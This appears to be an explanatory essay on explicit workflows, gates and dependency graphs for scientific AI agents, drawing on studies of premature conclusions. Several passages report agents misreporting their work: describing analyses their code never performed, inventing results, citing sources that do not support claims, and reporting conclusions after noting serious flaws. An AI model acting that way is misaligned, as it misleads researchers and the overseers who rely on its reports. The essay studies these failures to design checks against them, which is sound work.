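# Explicit workflows for scientific AI agents and their effect on premature conclusions

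## Scientific agents, workflows and premature conclusions

A scientific AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out research tasks. It can search the literature, run simulations, analyse data and write up the results, sometimes working unsupervised for hours. Some agents choose each action as they go, while others follow an explicit workflow, a set of steps with stated inputs, outputs and dependencies. One hope is that this structure will prevent premature conclusions, which are claims that an agent accepts or reports before it has gathered or used the evidence needed to support them.

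Suppose a chemist asks an agent whether a compound inhibits a protein, meaning that it slows or stops the protein's activity. The agent finds a paper whose abstract reports inhibition. It then drafts a good plan for an assay, or laboratory test, to measure the protein's activity at eight concentrations of the compound, run a known inhibitor alongside for comparison, and fit a curve. Although nobody has run the assay, the agent reports that the compound inhibits the protein, citing the paper and describing the assay. The answer may be right, but the chemist has no more evidence than the abstract contained and could easily believe there is more.

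### Five kinds of record

A careful chemist would distinguish five things here. A *retrieved statement* is text the agent found, such as the sentence in the abstract. It shows that someone made the claim, which may have been about the mouse version of the protein. A *plan* describes work not yet done. A *tool output* is what a program or instrument returned, such as a file of activity readings. It becomes a *checked result* once it has passed a stated test, such as the known inhibitor showing its usual strength in the same run. A *conclusion* is the claim the agent gives as its answer. The agent in the example had a retrieved statement, a plan and a conclusion, but its only tool output was a list of search hits.

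Plans and finished work are easy to confuse in a long conversation. *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026) describes a system that stores them separately, with proposed tasks in a work graph and task states, outputs and file references in an execution record.

Tool outputs and checked results look even more alike, since both are files of numbers. *Structure Before Intelligence* (Acharya, Al Amin and Qin, 2026) lists ways an analysis can finish without an error message and still support the wrong conclusion. For example, someone may have copied a parameter incorrectly, a summary may have come from an outdated input, or a numerical solver may have been too inaccurate for the quantity in question. A result can be complete (the program ended normally), intact (the file's bytes match the record) and available for use, but still be scientifically invalid.

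In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) had a language model label every step in the logs of agent runs as a hypothesis, evidence, a test, a judgement, an update or a commitment. They found untested claims, meaning hypotheses with no test attached, in 53% of the logs.

### The parts of an agent system

Builders use "harness", "scaffold" and "framework" for overlapping things, so it helps to fix one set of terms.

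| Term | Meaning | Example from the inhibitor case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A language model that works in a loop, choosing tool calls and reading their results | The model that searches for papers and reads what comes back |
| Tool | A program or instrument that the agent can call | A literature search, a curve-fitting program |
| Scaffold | All the software around a model that shapes its prompts, tool calls and stopping | A script that passes search results to the model and ends the session after 50 calls |
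| Orchestrator | The component that turns an objective into steps, assigns them to tools or agents and decides what runs next | A planner that turns the chemist's question into a search, an assay and an analysis |
| Dependency graph | A directed graph without cycles whose nodes are steps and whose edges say which step needs which output | An edge from "run the assay" to "fit the curve" |
| Artifact | A stored, identifiable product of a step | Version 2 of the file of readings |
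| Validator | A check that tests whether an artifact's content meets a stated condition | A test that the known inhibitor gave its usual value |
| Gate | A software rule that blocks the next step until a condition holds | The report cannot start until that test has passed |

*GraphFlow* (2026) formalizes the agent's loop. At step *t*, the agent receives an observation oₜ, holds a memory mₜ and picks an action aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ), where π is its policy. It then updates its memory to mₜ₊₁ = U(mₜ, oₜ, aₜ) and repeats. In a language-model agent, the policy is mostly the model, and the memory is mostly the text of the conversation. The scaffold, as Ríos-García and colleagues describe it, formats prompts, routes tool calls, appends the results to the conversation and repeats until a stopping condition is met.

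An orchestrator can be a model, ordinary code or a person. *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (Balis, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2026) describes one called the Conductor, which takes a geneticist's question in plain language and passes it to a second agent, which returns a workflow plan. The Conductor then waits for the geneticist's approval twice, once before the system sets up computers and again before the analysis runs. In *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (An, 2026), a human researcher coordinated the agents, and most of the work became specifying tasks and checking what the agents returned.

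A gate stops a run when a check fails, while a validator only reports the failure, and the run continues unless a person or program acts on it. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) presents Brain Researcher, a platform for analysing brain images, with gates that keep the model from accepting missing artifacts or promoting a claim that has no review verdict.

### Free loops and written workflows

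Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which predefined code paths direct the models and tools, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. A system can combine the two by using an agent for a single step of a workflow.

In a free loop, the model chooses each action based on the conversation so far. This suits problems whose steps nobody can list in advance, and Anthropic recommends it for these while warning that errors can compound. Because only the model's own judgement determines the order of actions, it could tell the chemist "yes" before running the assay.

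Agents' freedom also affects their choice of methods. Baker, Cain and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Science on Public Infrastructure*, asked 30 coding agents from three companies to plan the replication of one study of gene activity in a food-poisoning bacterium. The published methods left two details open, and the agents proposed 18 different pipelines. One agent from each company then carried out its plan on a local machine. All three departed from their plans while working around software problems, and together they produced 26 unversioned scripts. All three recovered the study's main findings, but the choice of reference genome could hide one toxin gene completely. *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026) raises a similar concern, that plausible results can hide errors of method when a general-purpose agent tackles a problem directly. Its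 remedy is a fixed order of three stages: research plan, computational tools, analysis.

In a workflow, the steps and their dependencies exist outside the conversation. Five nodes would do for the inhibitor question:

1. Search the literature. Needs the question; returns a table of reported values and the conditions behind them.
2. Design the assay. Needs the table; returns a protocol.
3. Run the assay. Needs the protocol; returns readings.
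4. Fit the curve and check the known inhibitor. Needs the readings; returns an estimate of the compound's strength and a verdict on the run.
5. Report. Needs the table from node 1 and the checked estimate from node 4.

Each node has an edge to the next, and node 1 also has an edge to node 5. The premature answer went from search to design (node 2) to report (node 5), but the graph has no edge from node 2 to node 5. Software that enforces the edges would not start the report, because node 4 has produced no output.

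That protection depends on the planner including every necessary edge. If the planner forgot the edge from 4 to 5, the graph would still pass the pre-run checks that *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* describes, such as whether every dependency points to a real task and whether the graph is free of cycles. Node 4 can also return a file that records a failed control. An edge only requires that the file exist, so catching the failure takes a validator and a gate.

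Researchers also return to earlier steps. If a control fails, they rerun the assay, which creates a cycle in a graph of the workflow. Alnasir (2026) points out in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* that a workflow need not be an acyclic graph, since some processes branch or repeat while they run. Acharya and colleagues keep their history acyclic by creating a new version of the artifact for every retry and keeping the failed version on file.

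Workflows differ in when they are written and whether people or models write them. The survey *Deep Research Agents* (2025) gives The AI Scientist, which automates research from idea to paper, as an example of a static workflow, one that goes through ideation, experimentation and reporting in that order. The drawback is that each new kind of task needs its own pipeline. Balis and colleagues let the model fill in a structured form, and ordinary code builds the graph from it, so identical forms always yield identical workflows. In *GraphFlow*, the agent may write or edit a diagram, but once a run starts, the software follows the diagram and calls a model only at nodes that specify one. The approach in Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* is closer to the free loop. The model divides the task at hand among parallel agents, and other agents try to refute their findings.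 The plan is a script that, according to Anthropic's documentation, people can read and rerun.

A model may do the planning in a workflow, but the workflow is still distinct because the plan becomes an object that other software executes and that a reader can compare with what happened. Alnasir observes that once a model's output decides which branch runs, a log showing that step B followed step A is no longer enough to explain why B ran instead of C. To support the comparison, the record must also include the model version, its input and the decision rule.

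### From DENDRAL to language-model agents

Inspectable machine reasoning in science is much older than language models. *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993) describes the program of the same name, which had a prototype in 1965, as the first application of AI to a problem of scientific reasoning. The program was designed to work out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum, the pattern of fragment weights produced when electrons break the molecule apart. A planner turned the data into constraints, and a generator listed every structure that fitted them, each exactly once. A third program predicted each candidate's spectrum and rejected the candidates whose predicted spectrum did not match the measured one.

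In one sample session, the generator received a formula, C₁₂H₁₄O, and nine further facts and assumptions about the compound. It returned 47 possible structures. The choice among them remained open, and only constraints that the chemist could read had ruled out other structures.

Ríos-García and colleagues cite DENDRAL as an example of a system whose every inference step was open to inspection. Lindsay and colleagues, who include its builders, make the slightly more modest claim that the programs recorded starting conditions, intermediate conclusions and results, along with a transcript and a trace of the reasoning steps, but offered no interactive explanations. The programs also covered a narrow field, and encoding the chemistry took thousands of hours.

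Workflow engines later automated the record-keeping, but not the reasoning about what results mean. Galaxy, which has served life scientists for over twenty years, lets people assemble analyses in a web browser from more than 7,500 tools, according to *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate*. Snakemake, first published in 2012, has users write rules that state how to make certain output files from certain input files. *Sustainable data analysis with Snakemake* (Mölder, Jablonski and colleagues, 2025) explains that when the user asks for the final file, the software works backwards, finds a rule for each missing input and so derives the graph. Nextflow connects processes through channels of data. *Software engineering for reproducible pipeline development in bioinformatics* describes how it identifies each task by a hash, a short fingerprint of the task's inputs and code. Balis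 and colleagues consider running workflows a largely solved problem, while specifying them still takes considerable manual work.

Language models brought back reasoning, but without the readable rules of earlier systems. *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (Shin, Souza and colleagues, 2025) cites ChemCrow, an early example that connected GPT-4 to 18 chemistry tools to plan syntheses. Current coding agents can write a pipeline, run it and interpret the output in one session. Some now connect to the older workflow engines. Baker and colleagues, for example, have agents run their steps on Galaxy, whose servers keep a record that the agents cannot edit.

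### Visible steps and enforced rules

The first question is whether explicit structure reduces premature conclusions at all. If it does, the second is whether this happens because people can see the steps or because software enforces rules about them. When the steps are visible, a chemist who checks the record can notice that an assay never ran and discard the answer. Software that enforces a rule requiring the assay withholds the answer even if nobody checks.

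Written instructions constrain a model less than rules enforced in code. Baker and colleagues distinguish advice in text files, tools with typed inputs, and code that every tool call must pass through. They rely on the code because a model can ignore a prompt. Their software checks with Galaxy that a job has finished before it lets the agent mark the step complete.

Studies disagree on how much the software around the model matters. After more than 25,000 agent runs, Ríos-García and colleagues attribute 41.4% of the explained variation in success to the model's reasoning ability and 1.5% to the scaffold, and conclude that better scaffolds alone will not repair the reasoning. But both of their scaffolds were free loops, so the comparison has little bearing on gates, and newer models have since overtaken the three they tested. Acharya and colleagues found nearly the reverse when they injected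 faults into two fixed workflows. Whether invalid results got through depended on the enforced rules, and adding a language model brought no measurable benefit. But their experiment counted only wrong numbers in workflows that people had already specified, and an agent that answers too early can go wrong in other ways.

Proponents of enforcement acknowledge its limits. According to *El Agente Gráfico* (2026), a schema (a formal description of the permitted data) can enforce the structure of a workflow's state, and run records let people verify the procedure, but determining whether the evidence answers the research question requires domain knowledge and empirical evidence. Baker and colleagues likewise guarantee the record of what the agent did, but not the correctness of its analytical choices.

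If seeing the steps is enough to guard against premature conclusions, a free loop with good logs should do nearly as well as a gated workflow and would be much easier to build. Otherwise, even complete logs add little protection when nobody reads them.

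## How agents conclude too early, and how often

Agents can conclude too early in at least four ways. They can take a retrieved source as proof, deliver a plan instead of doing the work, treat an empty search as proof that something does not exist, or accept a finished run as a valid result. A rule that prevents one of these may miss the others. For example, requiring a completed assay does not catch a failed control.

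### Four forms, with examples

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 research tasks built from published papers. Each task described what the field believed and what remained unexplained, but left out the paper's findings. Eight combinations of model and scaffold each attempted every task, and the researchers kept the programs, data files, logs and reports from all 800 runs.

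One task concerned how a hereditary interpretation of an early study of heredity came to prevail. An agent running claude-sonnet-5 found a paper arguing that the study's diagrams had settled the question. The agent adopted that thesis as its hypothesis, cited the paper as having established it, and then presented it as its own conclusion. In its self-review, it admitted that it had no data on how readers had received the diagrams, but it never considered whether its whole argument only repeated the paper's. The automated scorer gave the agent full marks.

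A source can also be real and relevant without supporting the claim it is cited for. Another claude-sonnet-5 run made a claim about the chemical composition of the rock near the Earth's core and cited a paper that uses temperature to explain how seismic waves weaken there.

*SciExplore* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem when it tested language models and search agents on 103 expert-written literature and database tasks. Even after finding the right paper, models tended to rely on the abstract and miss later details that contradicted or corrected it. In the inhibitor example, one such detail might be that the protein came from a mouse.

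In the plainest case of an agent delivering a plan instead of the work, the run lasted about 65 seconds. The agent, running qwen3.7-max, was supposed to work alone through to a final report. It wrote a hypothesis, an alternative it had rejected and a test that could disprove the hypothesis, then said it was ready for its next instruction and ended the run without writing any code. The agent described this output accurately, so nobody would mistake it for a finding.

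Work that was planned but never done is harder to spot in a finished report. On the heredity task, an agent running deepseek-v4-pro reported that it had catalogued 30 environmental remarks in one historical text and 14 hereditary assertions in another as a robustness check. Its code contained no such catalogue, only about twenty scores the agent had assigned by hand. This report also got full marks, because the scorer did not compare it with the code. Fei and colleagues describe the general pattern as agents writing up the work they meant to do.

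The empty search occurred in a task on the greenhouse-gas footprint of argan oil. An agent running glm-5.2 looked for the energy used in pressing the oil, found nothing, and recorded that the figure was not readily available. It did not try the standard databases for such figures. It used numbers for rapeseed and coconut oil instead, and disclosed the substitution among its limitations.

Tang and colleagues saw agents go further and treat the lack of an immediate match as proof that their target did not exist. They link such failures to how agents search. A human expert tends to narrow a database with filters, while an agent often guesses the answer from memory, then searches for confirmation. An empty result may then mean only that the guess was wrong. When searches stalled, some models invented details to make a partial match fit the question.

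Tang and colleagues give examples of these errors but no rates. They also suggest that search can make guessing worse, because some models scored lower with search than without it. On database navigation, however, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each got only one fewer question right out of 39 with search.

A run can also finish normally and return nonsense. An agent running deepseek-v4-pro rebuilt a published method for estimating the time of day from gene activity and tested it on synthetic data. The program gave roughly the same time, 11.5 hours, for every sample. Its estimates were within two hours of the correct time for 16.7% of samples, the rate expected by chance. The most likely explanation is a broken program, but the agent concluded that the published method depends on special features of real biological data.

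*ElectrolyteMD-Bench* (Wu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and scaffold. Each had to simulate three battery electrolytes, the liquids that carry lithium ions between electrodes, and calculate properties such as conductivity. All 24 simulations produced valid records of how the atoms moved, but none of the eight studies met every scientific requirement. The best study used sound methods but had too little data for some properties. Of the others, three left required analyses incomplete, two calculated other quantities in place of the required one, and two contained errors in formulas or definitions.

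Some of these agents declared the study complete while acknowledging that required analyses were unfinished. Others blamed a shortage of data for an error of method that more simulation would not fix. The benchmark is limited because each combination carried out only one study, and Wu and colleagues wrote their detailed criteria after seeing the agents' results. Even so, a workflow that checked only whether each simulation had finished would have passed all 24.

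### How often agents leave claims untested

Ríos-García and colleagues tried to count such failures across more than 25,000 runs in eight domains. In four of them, the agent has to carry out a known procedure correctly: simulating materials, placing a molecule on a catalyst surface, training a model to predict the energies of materials, or operating an atomic force microscope, which maps surfaces at the nanometre scale. A fifth, planning the synthesis of a molecule, requires searching through many possible routes. In the other three, the agent must work out something hidden: the structure of a compound from its spectra, the ions in a solution, or the layout of a resistor network.

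The researchers paired three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B) with two scaffolds. The best pairs had near-perfect scores on guided simulation and surface building, but no pair reached 60% on the broadest versions of the ion and spectra tasks.

To study the reasoning, they took a sample of logs balanced across domains and models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each log and then, in a second pass, drew links between them. A link might record that a test addresses a hypothesis, that a result informs a judgement, or that a result contradicts a hypothesis. The model had to support every label and link with a quotation from the log. Software then searched the resulting graphs for fixed patterns, with these results:

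| Pattern | What counts | All logs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs never updated | The agent revises no hypothesis anywhere in the log | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Evidence ignored | The agent collects a result and never uses it | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Untested claim | A hypothesis has no link to a test | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Revision after refutation | Contrary evidence leads to a new hypothesis | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
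| Several independent tests | More than one test bears on the same hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

In one log behind these figures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a compound with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂. It queried a tool for molecules with that formula and received 20 candidates, including the correct one, but then guessed structures one at a time without using the list to narrow the options. In another log, GPT-4o mistook a directory for the file that describes the forces between atoms, and when the simulation failed, it attributed the failure to the heating rate. It proposed six hypotheses in all and revised none of them.

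The percentages can mislead because a log is counted if the agent ignores evidence even once, so an agent that makes more tool calls has more chances to be counted. That may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three models, has the highest rate, since it also tended to make the most calls. The labelling instructions also defined every tool response as evidence, which could include a routine message about a file. This may help explain why the rate was higher in the domains with a known procedure (82%) than in those with something hidden to find (60%).

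Similarly, the 71% includes any log in which the agent had no reason to revise its first hypothesis because it was right and survived its tests. The rate of untested claims is more relevant to premature conclusions, and it rises to 63% in the domains with something hidden. But an untested claim may be a passing remark rather than the final answer. Agents committed to a hypothesis before testing it much less often, in 5% to 11% of logs depending on the model.

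One of the three models under study also produced the labels. Three experts reviewed its labels and links for 25 logs and agreed with 95.7% of them, slightly more often than they agreed with one another (92.6%). But they were checking existing labels, which is easier than labelling a log from scratch and makes agreement more likely. The appendix also gives two different rates of ignored evidence for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 88% in the text and 81% in the table. The figures are good enough to show that these patterns are common, but not to draw conclusions from small differences between them.

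### What the 1.5% measures

The case that Ríos-García and colleagues make against relying on better scaffolds is partly statistical. They first gave each model separate quiz questions on the knowledge and reasoning that each domain requires, and described the chance that model *j* answers question *i* correctly as

P(correct) = σ(aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ))

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, bᵢ is the question's difficulty, aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. They then used the estimated abilities, the domain and breadth of the task, the scaffold and the length of the tool descriptions to predict success on the actual tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, the scaffold for 1.5% and the length of the tool descriptions for 0.1%.

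The 1.5% figure comes from comparing two scaffolds that hardly differ. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as a single stream of text. In structured tool calling, the model provider's software extracts the tool's name and arguments from the model's output. Both are free loops that don't require the model to record claims or evidence and can't reject an answer because a hypothesis is untested.

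The 1.5% is evidence only that the format of tool calls matters little, because the experiment did not vary enforcement. Ríos-García and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that their scores show what minimal scaffolds achieve, without planners, teams of agents or other advanced orchestration, but their conclusion about scaffolds extends beyond the minimal ones they tested.

Better software may also reduce some of the difference between models. GPT-OSS-120B produced malformed responses in 41% of its logs, compared with 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the scaffolds could not repair these responses and retry.

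Their other evidence is an experiment in which agents continued from part of an earlier successful run. The researchers replayed either the first one or two steps from that run's log or all but the last one or two, then let the agent take over. The tools ran again during the replay, so the agent saw live results. Each condition had 15 trials per task, and the researchers used only tasks that agents sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

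When the task was to train a predictive model, giving the agent one or two good steps was enough to raise its success rate above the usual level. On the spectra, ion and synthesis tasks, success rose only when the agent received nearly the whole solution.

The researchers call this an extreme form of scaffolding, and it counts against the idea that agents only need a good start. But the agent can still ignore the better text that the replay gives it, so the replay does not show what happens when software blocks the agent from continuing until it has run a test.

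Replaying nearly complete failed runs gives more reason to think such a refusal could help. Success fell to 12% or less on the spectra and ion tasks but stayed at 40% or more on the predictive-model task. Agents that inherited a mostly wrong line of reasoning rarely recovered from it. A check that caught the error before later steps built on it would have left less faulty reasoning to overcome, although the experiment did not test this.

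### Newer models

Fei and colleagues did 800 runs, 100 with each model, and included several newer models from 2026. Their tasks, labels and scaffolds differ from those of Ríos-García and colleagues, so the runs are not a replication. The table shows how often the failures most relevant here occurred, along with the rates for opus-4.8, which had the fewest failures overall, and gpt-5-mini, which gave up early most often.

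| Failure | All runs | opus-4.8 | gpt-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion does not follow from the method | 77.5% | 80% | 73% |
| Code differs from the described method | 72.1% | 63% | 54% |
| Search stops too soon | 54.9% | 58% | 49% |
| Bug or noise reported as a finding | 52.4% | 50% | 45% |
| Citation does not support the claim | 19.0% | 26% | 4% |
| Agent gives up early | 16.1% | 7% | 44% |
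| Invented results | 15.6% | 3% | 6% |

Opus-4.8 gave up much less often than gpt-5-mini and seldom invented results, but it was no better at drawing only the conclusions its work supported. Its unsupported conclusions could mislead readers more easily, because a complete report with real numbers looks more trustworthy than an abandoned one.

These rates are probably too high, however. The judge was a Claude Opus 5 agent with access to each run's files, and it was instructed to find 25 to 40 distinct problems per run. Software rejected any analysis with fewer than a minimum number of problems and required more on the next attempt. Human experts confirmed 85% of the failures the judge reported in a sample of 50 runs, but they worked under the same instructions. A judge with a quota will find more faults than one without, so the comparison between models is more informative than the absolute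 rates.

Fei and colleagues attribute the problem to the models because the same failures recurred in all eight combinations of model and scaffold. Their design cannreally separate the effects of the two, since six of the eight models ran in the same scaffold, Claude Code, and no model ran in more than one. Fei and colleagues leave open whether better orchestration would help.

In these runs, the workflow existed only as instructions in the prompt. It had six stages, from forming a hypothesis to reviewing the report, and agents were told to record what result would prove them wrong, which alternative explanations they had considered, and the weakest point of their argument. Agents often complied, but in 82.5% of runs they identified a serious flaw and still reported the conclusion. One glm-5.2 agent submitted its final file with the review field still reading "To be filled in Stage F." No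 software checked the field before the run ended.

The same prompt may have encouraged agents to rush. It instructed them to save a preliminary answer as soon as they had a first grounded result, because the automated scorer would read only the saved file. This leaves an answer to score if time runs out, but it also has agents record a conclusion before they have done most of their checking.

### Settling early and being wrong

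An agent that settles on an answer early may still be right. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of settling inside the model. They ran Llama-3.1-70B, an older open-weight model, ten times on each of 100 general-knowledge questions that required searching. At each step they recorded the model's hidden state, a list of 8,192 numbers that the model computes internally while producing text. They then measured how similar the hidden states were across repeated runs of the same question:

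Similarity = the average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of runs *i* and *j*

Here hᵢ is the hidden state of run *i*, and the cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction. If the runs have similar states at step 4, Mehta and Datta say the agent shows "representational commitment". They use "premature commitment" only when settling early prevents a useful revision.

When the hidden states at step 4 were more similar across runs of the same question, those runs went on to be more consistent in length. The correlation was modest (−0.35 between similarity and variation in length) and disappeared on the harder half of the questions, though it recurred in two other models and on a second set of questions. Much of it arose because runs that had retrieved similar text tended to have similar states and behave alike. Once the researchers accounted for the overlap in the text, the hidden states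 added almost nothing to the prediction of how consistent the run lengths would be.

Settling was also a poor indicator of correctness. Average similarity was 0.90 for the 62 questions that the agent usually answered correctly and 0.93 for the 21 that it usually answered wrongly but consistently. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. The hidden states were also not a reliable way to tell correct runs from incorrect ones.

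The researchers also told the agent at step 3 to commit to one strategy, and compared the results with those from adding neutral text of the same length. Run lengths varied 28% less with the instruction, but accuracy was nearly the same, at 90.8% compared with 90.2% for the neutral text. Without any added text, accuracy was 92.3%.

The experiments used older models and trivia rather than science, so the numbers may not carry over. The distinction is still useful when designing a check. Someone who runs the inhibitor agent ten times and gets "yes" every time may have learned only that all ten runs found the same abstract. Mehta and Datta could predict fairly well from three unfinished runs which questions would produce erratic behaviour, and they suggest using such a signal to decide where to gather more evidence or ask for human review. The correctness of the answer has to be checked separately.

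## Turning a research question into a dependency graph

A workflow's protection against premature conclusions depends on how a person or model turns a plain-language question into a graph of steps, because software can enforce only what the plan contains. Balis and colleagues explain their system with the example "compare European and African populations in the HLA region". The HLA region is a stretch of chromosome 6 whose genes help the immune system tell the body's own cells from foreign ones. The data come from the 1000 Genomes Project, a public catalogue of human genetic variation.

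### From a sentence to a form

The language model turns the question into a form called the structured intent, with fields such as populations, chromosomes, regions and type of analysis. For the HLA question, the correct entries are EUR and AFR (the project's codes for its European and African groups), chromosome 6, positions 28,477,797 to 33,448,354, and a population comparison. The positions refer to the GRCh37 version of the human reference genome, and the same numbers mark a different stretch of DNA in another version.

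Models often get details wrong from memory, so experts write five reference documents for the model to consult, which Balis and colleagues call Skills. Two contain vocabulary: population names with their codes, and regions with their coordinates. Another two cover strategy, linking research topics to regions and listing where to get the data. The fifth describes the available tools. A geneticist who spots a mistake can correct the text without retraining the model.

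The researchers measured the effect on 150 queries that Claude Opus 4.6 generated and a genomics specialist verified. A form counted as correct only if every scored field matched exactly. The table gives the percentage of correct forms.

| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 39.3 | 27.4 |
| Vocabulary only | 80.0 | 78.7 | 70.7 |
| Strategy only | 57.3 | 48.7 | 40.0 |
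| All five | 83.3 | 80.0 | 62.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the two vocabulary documents. GPT-4.1-mini, the smallest model, did worse with all five documents than with those two alone. Balis and colleagues do not explain why, but a weaker model may have had trouble finding the relevant entries in a longer text.

The scores without Skills look low partly because the marking was strict. A model that named the right gene but gave slightly wrong coordinates failed. With the vocabulary documents, every model correctly answered all the queries that used exact codes or common names. Queries that only implied a region were harder, such as "breast cancer susceptibility", which should lead to the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2. On these, Opus went from 10% to 86.7% with all the Skills.

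Even the best combination got at least one field wrong in one query out of six. The rest of the system would then carry out the wrong request without reporting an error.

Ordinary code then builds the graph from the completed form by applying fixed rules, so the same entries produce the same steps and edges. If the model wrote the graph directly, randomness in its text generation could add a step in one run and drop it in the next.

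The guarantee does not cover the first stage, where the model may interpret the same question in two ways and fill in two different forms. A wrong form also produces the same wrong graph every time. Because the system adjusts the number of parallel jobs after measuring the data, identical graphs require identical measurements as well as identical forms.

### Working backwards from the deliverable

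The planner next defines the deliverable, the output that the user asked for and may rely on. Here it could be a report on which genetic variants differ in frequency between the two groups. The planner then lists what the report needs, what those inputs need, and so on until it reaches inputs it can download. A simplified version of the HLA job has six steps, shown here with invented durations.

| Step | Needs | Minutes |
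|---|---|---|
| Fetch the HLA variants | Coordinates from the form | 5 |
| Fetch the sample list (who belongs to which group) | Group codes from the form | 5 |
| Filter for Europeans | Variants, sample list | 10 |
| Filter for Africans | Variants, sample list | 10 |
| Compare the groups | Both filtered sets | 8 |
| Write the report | The comparison | 2 |

Each step also needs a tool, and the planner can match tools to steps only if every tool has a description of its inputs and outputs. To fetch the variants, Balis and colleagues use a program that extracts one region from a large file. In the Skill on data sources, the expert estimates that this means downloading 50 MB instead of 943 MB for the whole chromosome. When they ran the system, it downloaded 1.57 GB out of 13 GB, which avoided 88% of the transfer but was about thirty times the expert's estimate.

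A model that chooses tools by reading the question can easily miss one it needs, such as the tool that fetches the sample list. *VADAOrchestra* (Baldazzi, Bellomarini and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy built for analysts at a central bank. In its dependency graph, the nodes are the tables that tools produce, and the edges record which tables a tool needs to produce another. After the model selects some tools, software looks up the tables they need, adds any missing tools that produce those tables, and repeats this for the tools it added. The process must end because the catalogue of tools is finite and the graph has no cycles.

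Suppose an analyst asks about a bank's largest exposures (the amounts it has lent or committed to each borrower). The model selects the tool that calculates exposures, and the software adds the tools that fetch loans and credit lines. In the HLA example, the software would likewise add the forgotten download, because the filters need a sample list.

The graph's nodes are tables rather than individual calls, so it stays small even if the agent calls one tool fifty times. Baldazzi and colleagues write that the orchestrator can never omit a required computation, but this is true only of computations that some tool's description lists as a requirement.

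### Ordering the steps

The planner now needs an order in which every step comes after the steps it depends on, known as a topological order. Kahn's algorithm, from 1962, finds one and checks for cycles at the same time:

1. For each step, count the prerequisites that the order does not yet contain.
2. Put every step with a count of zero in a queue.
3. Take a step from the queue, add it to the order, and subtract one from the count of each step that needs it. Any count that reaches zero puts its step in the queue.
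4. Repeat until the queue is empty. If some steps are left over, the graph contains a cycle.

For the HLA job, the counts change like this:

| Step added to the order | Filter Europeans | Filter Africans | Compare | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Fetch variants | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fetch sample list | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Filter Europeans | in order | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter Africans | in order | in order | 0 | 1 |
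| Compare | in order | in order | in order | 0 |
| Report | in order | in order | in order | in order |

Suppose the filters had to keep only variants that differ between the two groups. They would need the output of the comparison, which needs the output of the filters. Kahn's algorithm would order the two downloads and stop with the other four steps unordered.

A planner could remove this cycle by running a first comparison, filtering on its result and then comparing again. The new graph would pass the check. But the second comparison would find differences partly because the filter had selected for them, so the reasoning would still be circular.

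Steps that do not depend on each other can run at the same time. The HLA job has four stages: both downloads, both filters, the comparison and the report. One after another, the steps take 5 + 5 + 10 + 10 + 8 + 2 = 40 minutes. With enough computers, each step finishes at

finish(v) = duration(v) + the latest finish(u) among the steps *u* that *v* needs

and a step with no prerequisites finishes after its own duration. The downloads finish at minute 5, the filters at 15, the comparison at 23 and the report at 25. The parallel run saves 15 minutes, but it does the same analysis and supports the same conclusion as the slower one.

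### Asking the scientist

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes an architecture for systems of agents that separates a plan from permission to run it. It defines a plan as P = (V, E, φ, ω), where V is the set of steps, E the dependency edges, φ the steps' constraints and preconditions, and ω the rules for recovering, stopping or calling in a person. An authorized person or system must approve the plan before it can run, and later changes may require new approval.

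In the system that Balis and colleagues built, the first request for approval includes a readable description of the plan. The geneticist can approve it, reject it or send corrections, which the system combines with the original question before planning again. This first review is the best opportunity to catch a wrong population or region. The second request gives the number of tasks, the expected peak storage and the projected running time. These figures help the geneticist decide whether there is enough storage and time to run the job, but not whether it answers the question.

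### Fixed and adaptive plans

An obvious objection is that researchers often cannot list all the steps in advance. What they should do second may depend on what they find first, and a fixed graph could commit them to work that the first result has made pointless. Designers have responded by leaving different parts of the plan open:

| Kind of plan | Decided before the run | Decided during the run |
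|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | All steps and edges | Nothing, unless a new version replaces the plan |
| Graph completed after measurement | The analysis and its inputs | The number of parallel jobs |
| Hierarchical task network | The main tasks and their order | How to break each task into smaller ones |
| Replanning | A first set of steps | Further steps, depending on the results |

*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) argues for fixed plans. Its design, Graph Harness, allows no change to the steps or edges within one version of a plan. Software starts each step once everything it depends on has run. If a step fails, the system retries it, then tries a local repair, and writes a new version of the plan only if both fail. These limits should keep an agent from retrying a hopeless approach forever or abandoning a sound plan after a brief fault. They also leave a record of which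 plan was in force at each point, so if an agent dropped a difficult test halfway through, the change would appear as a new version.

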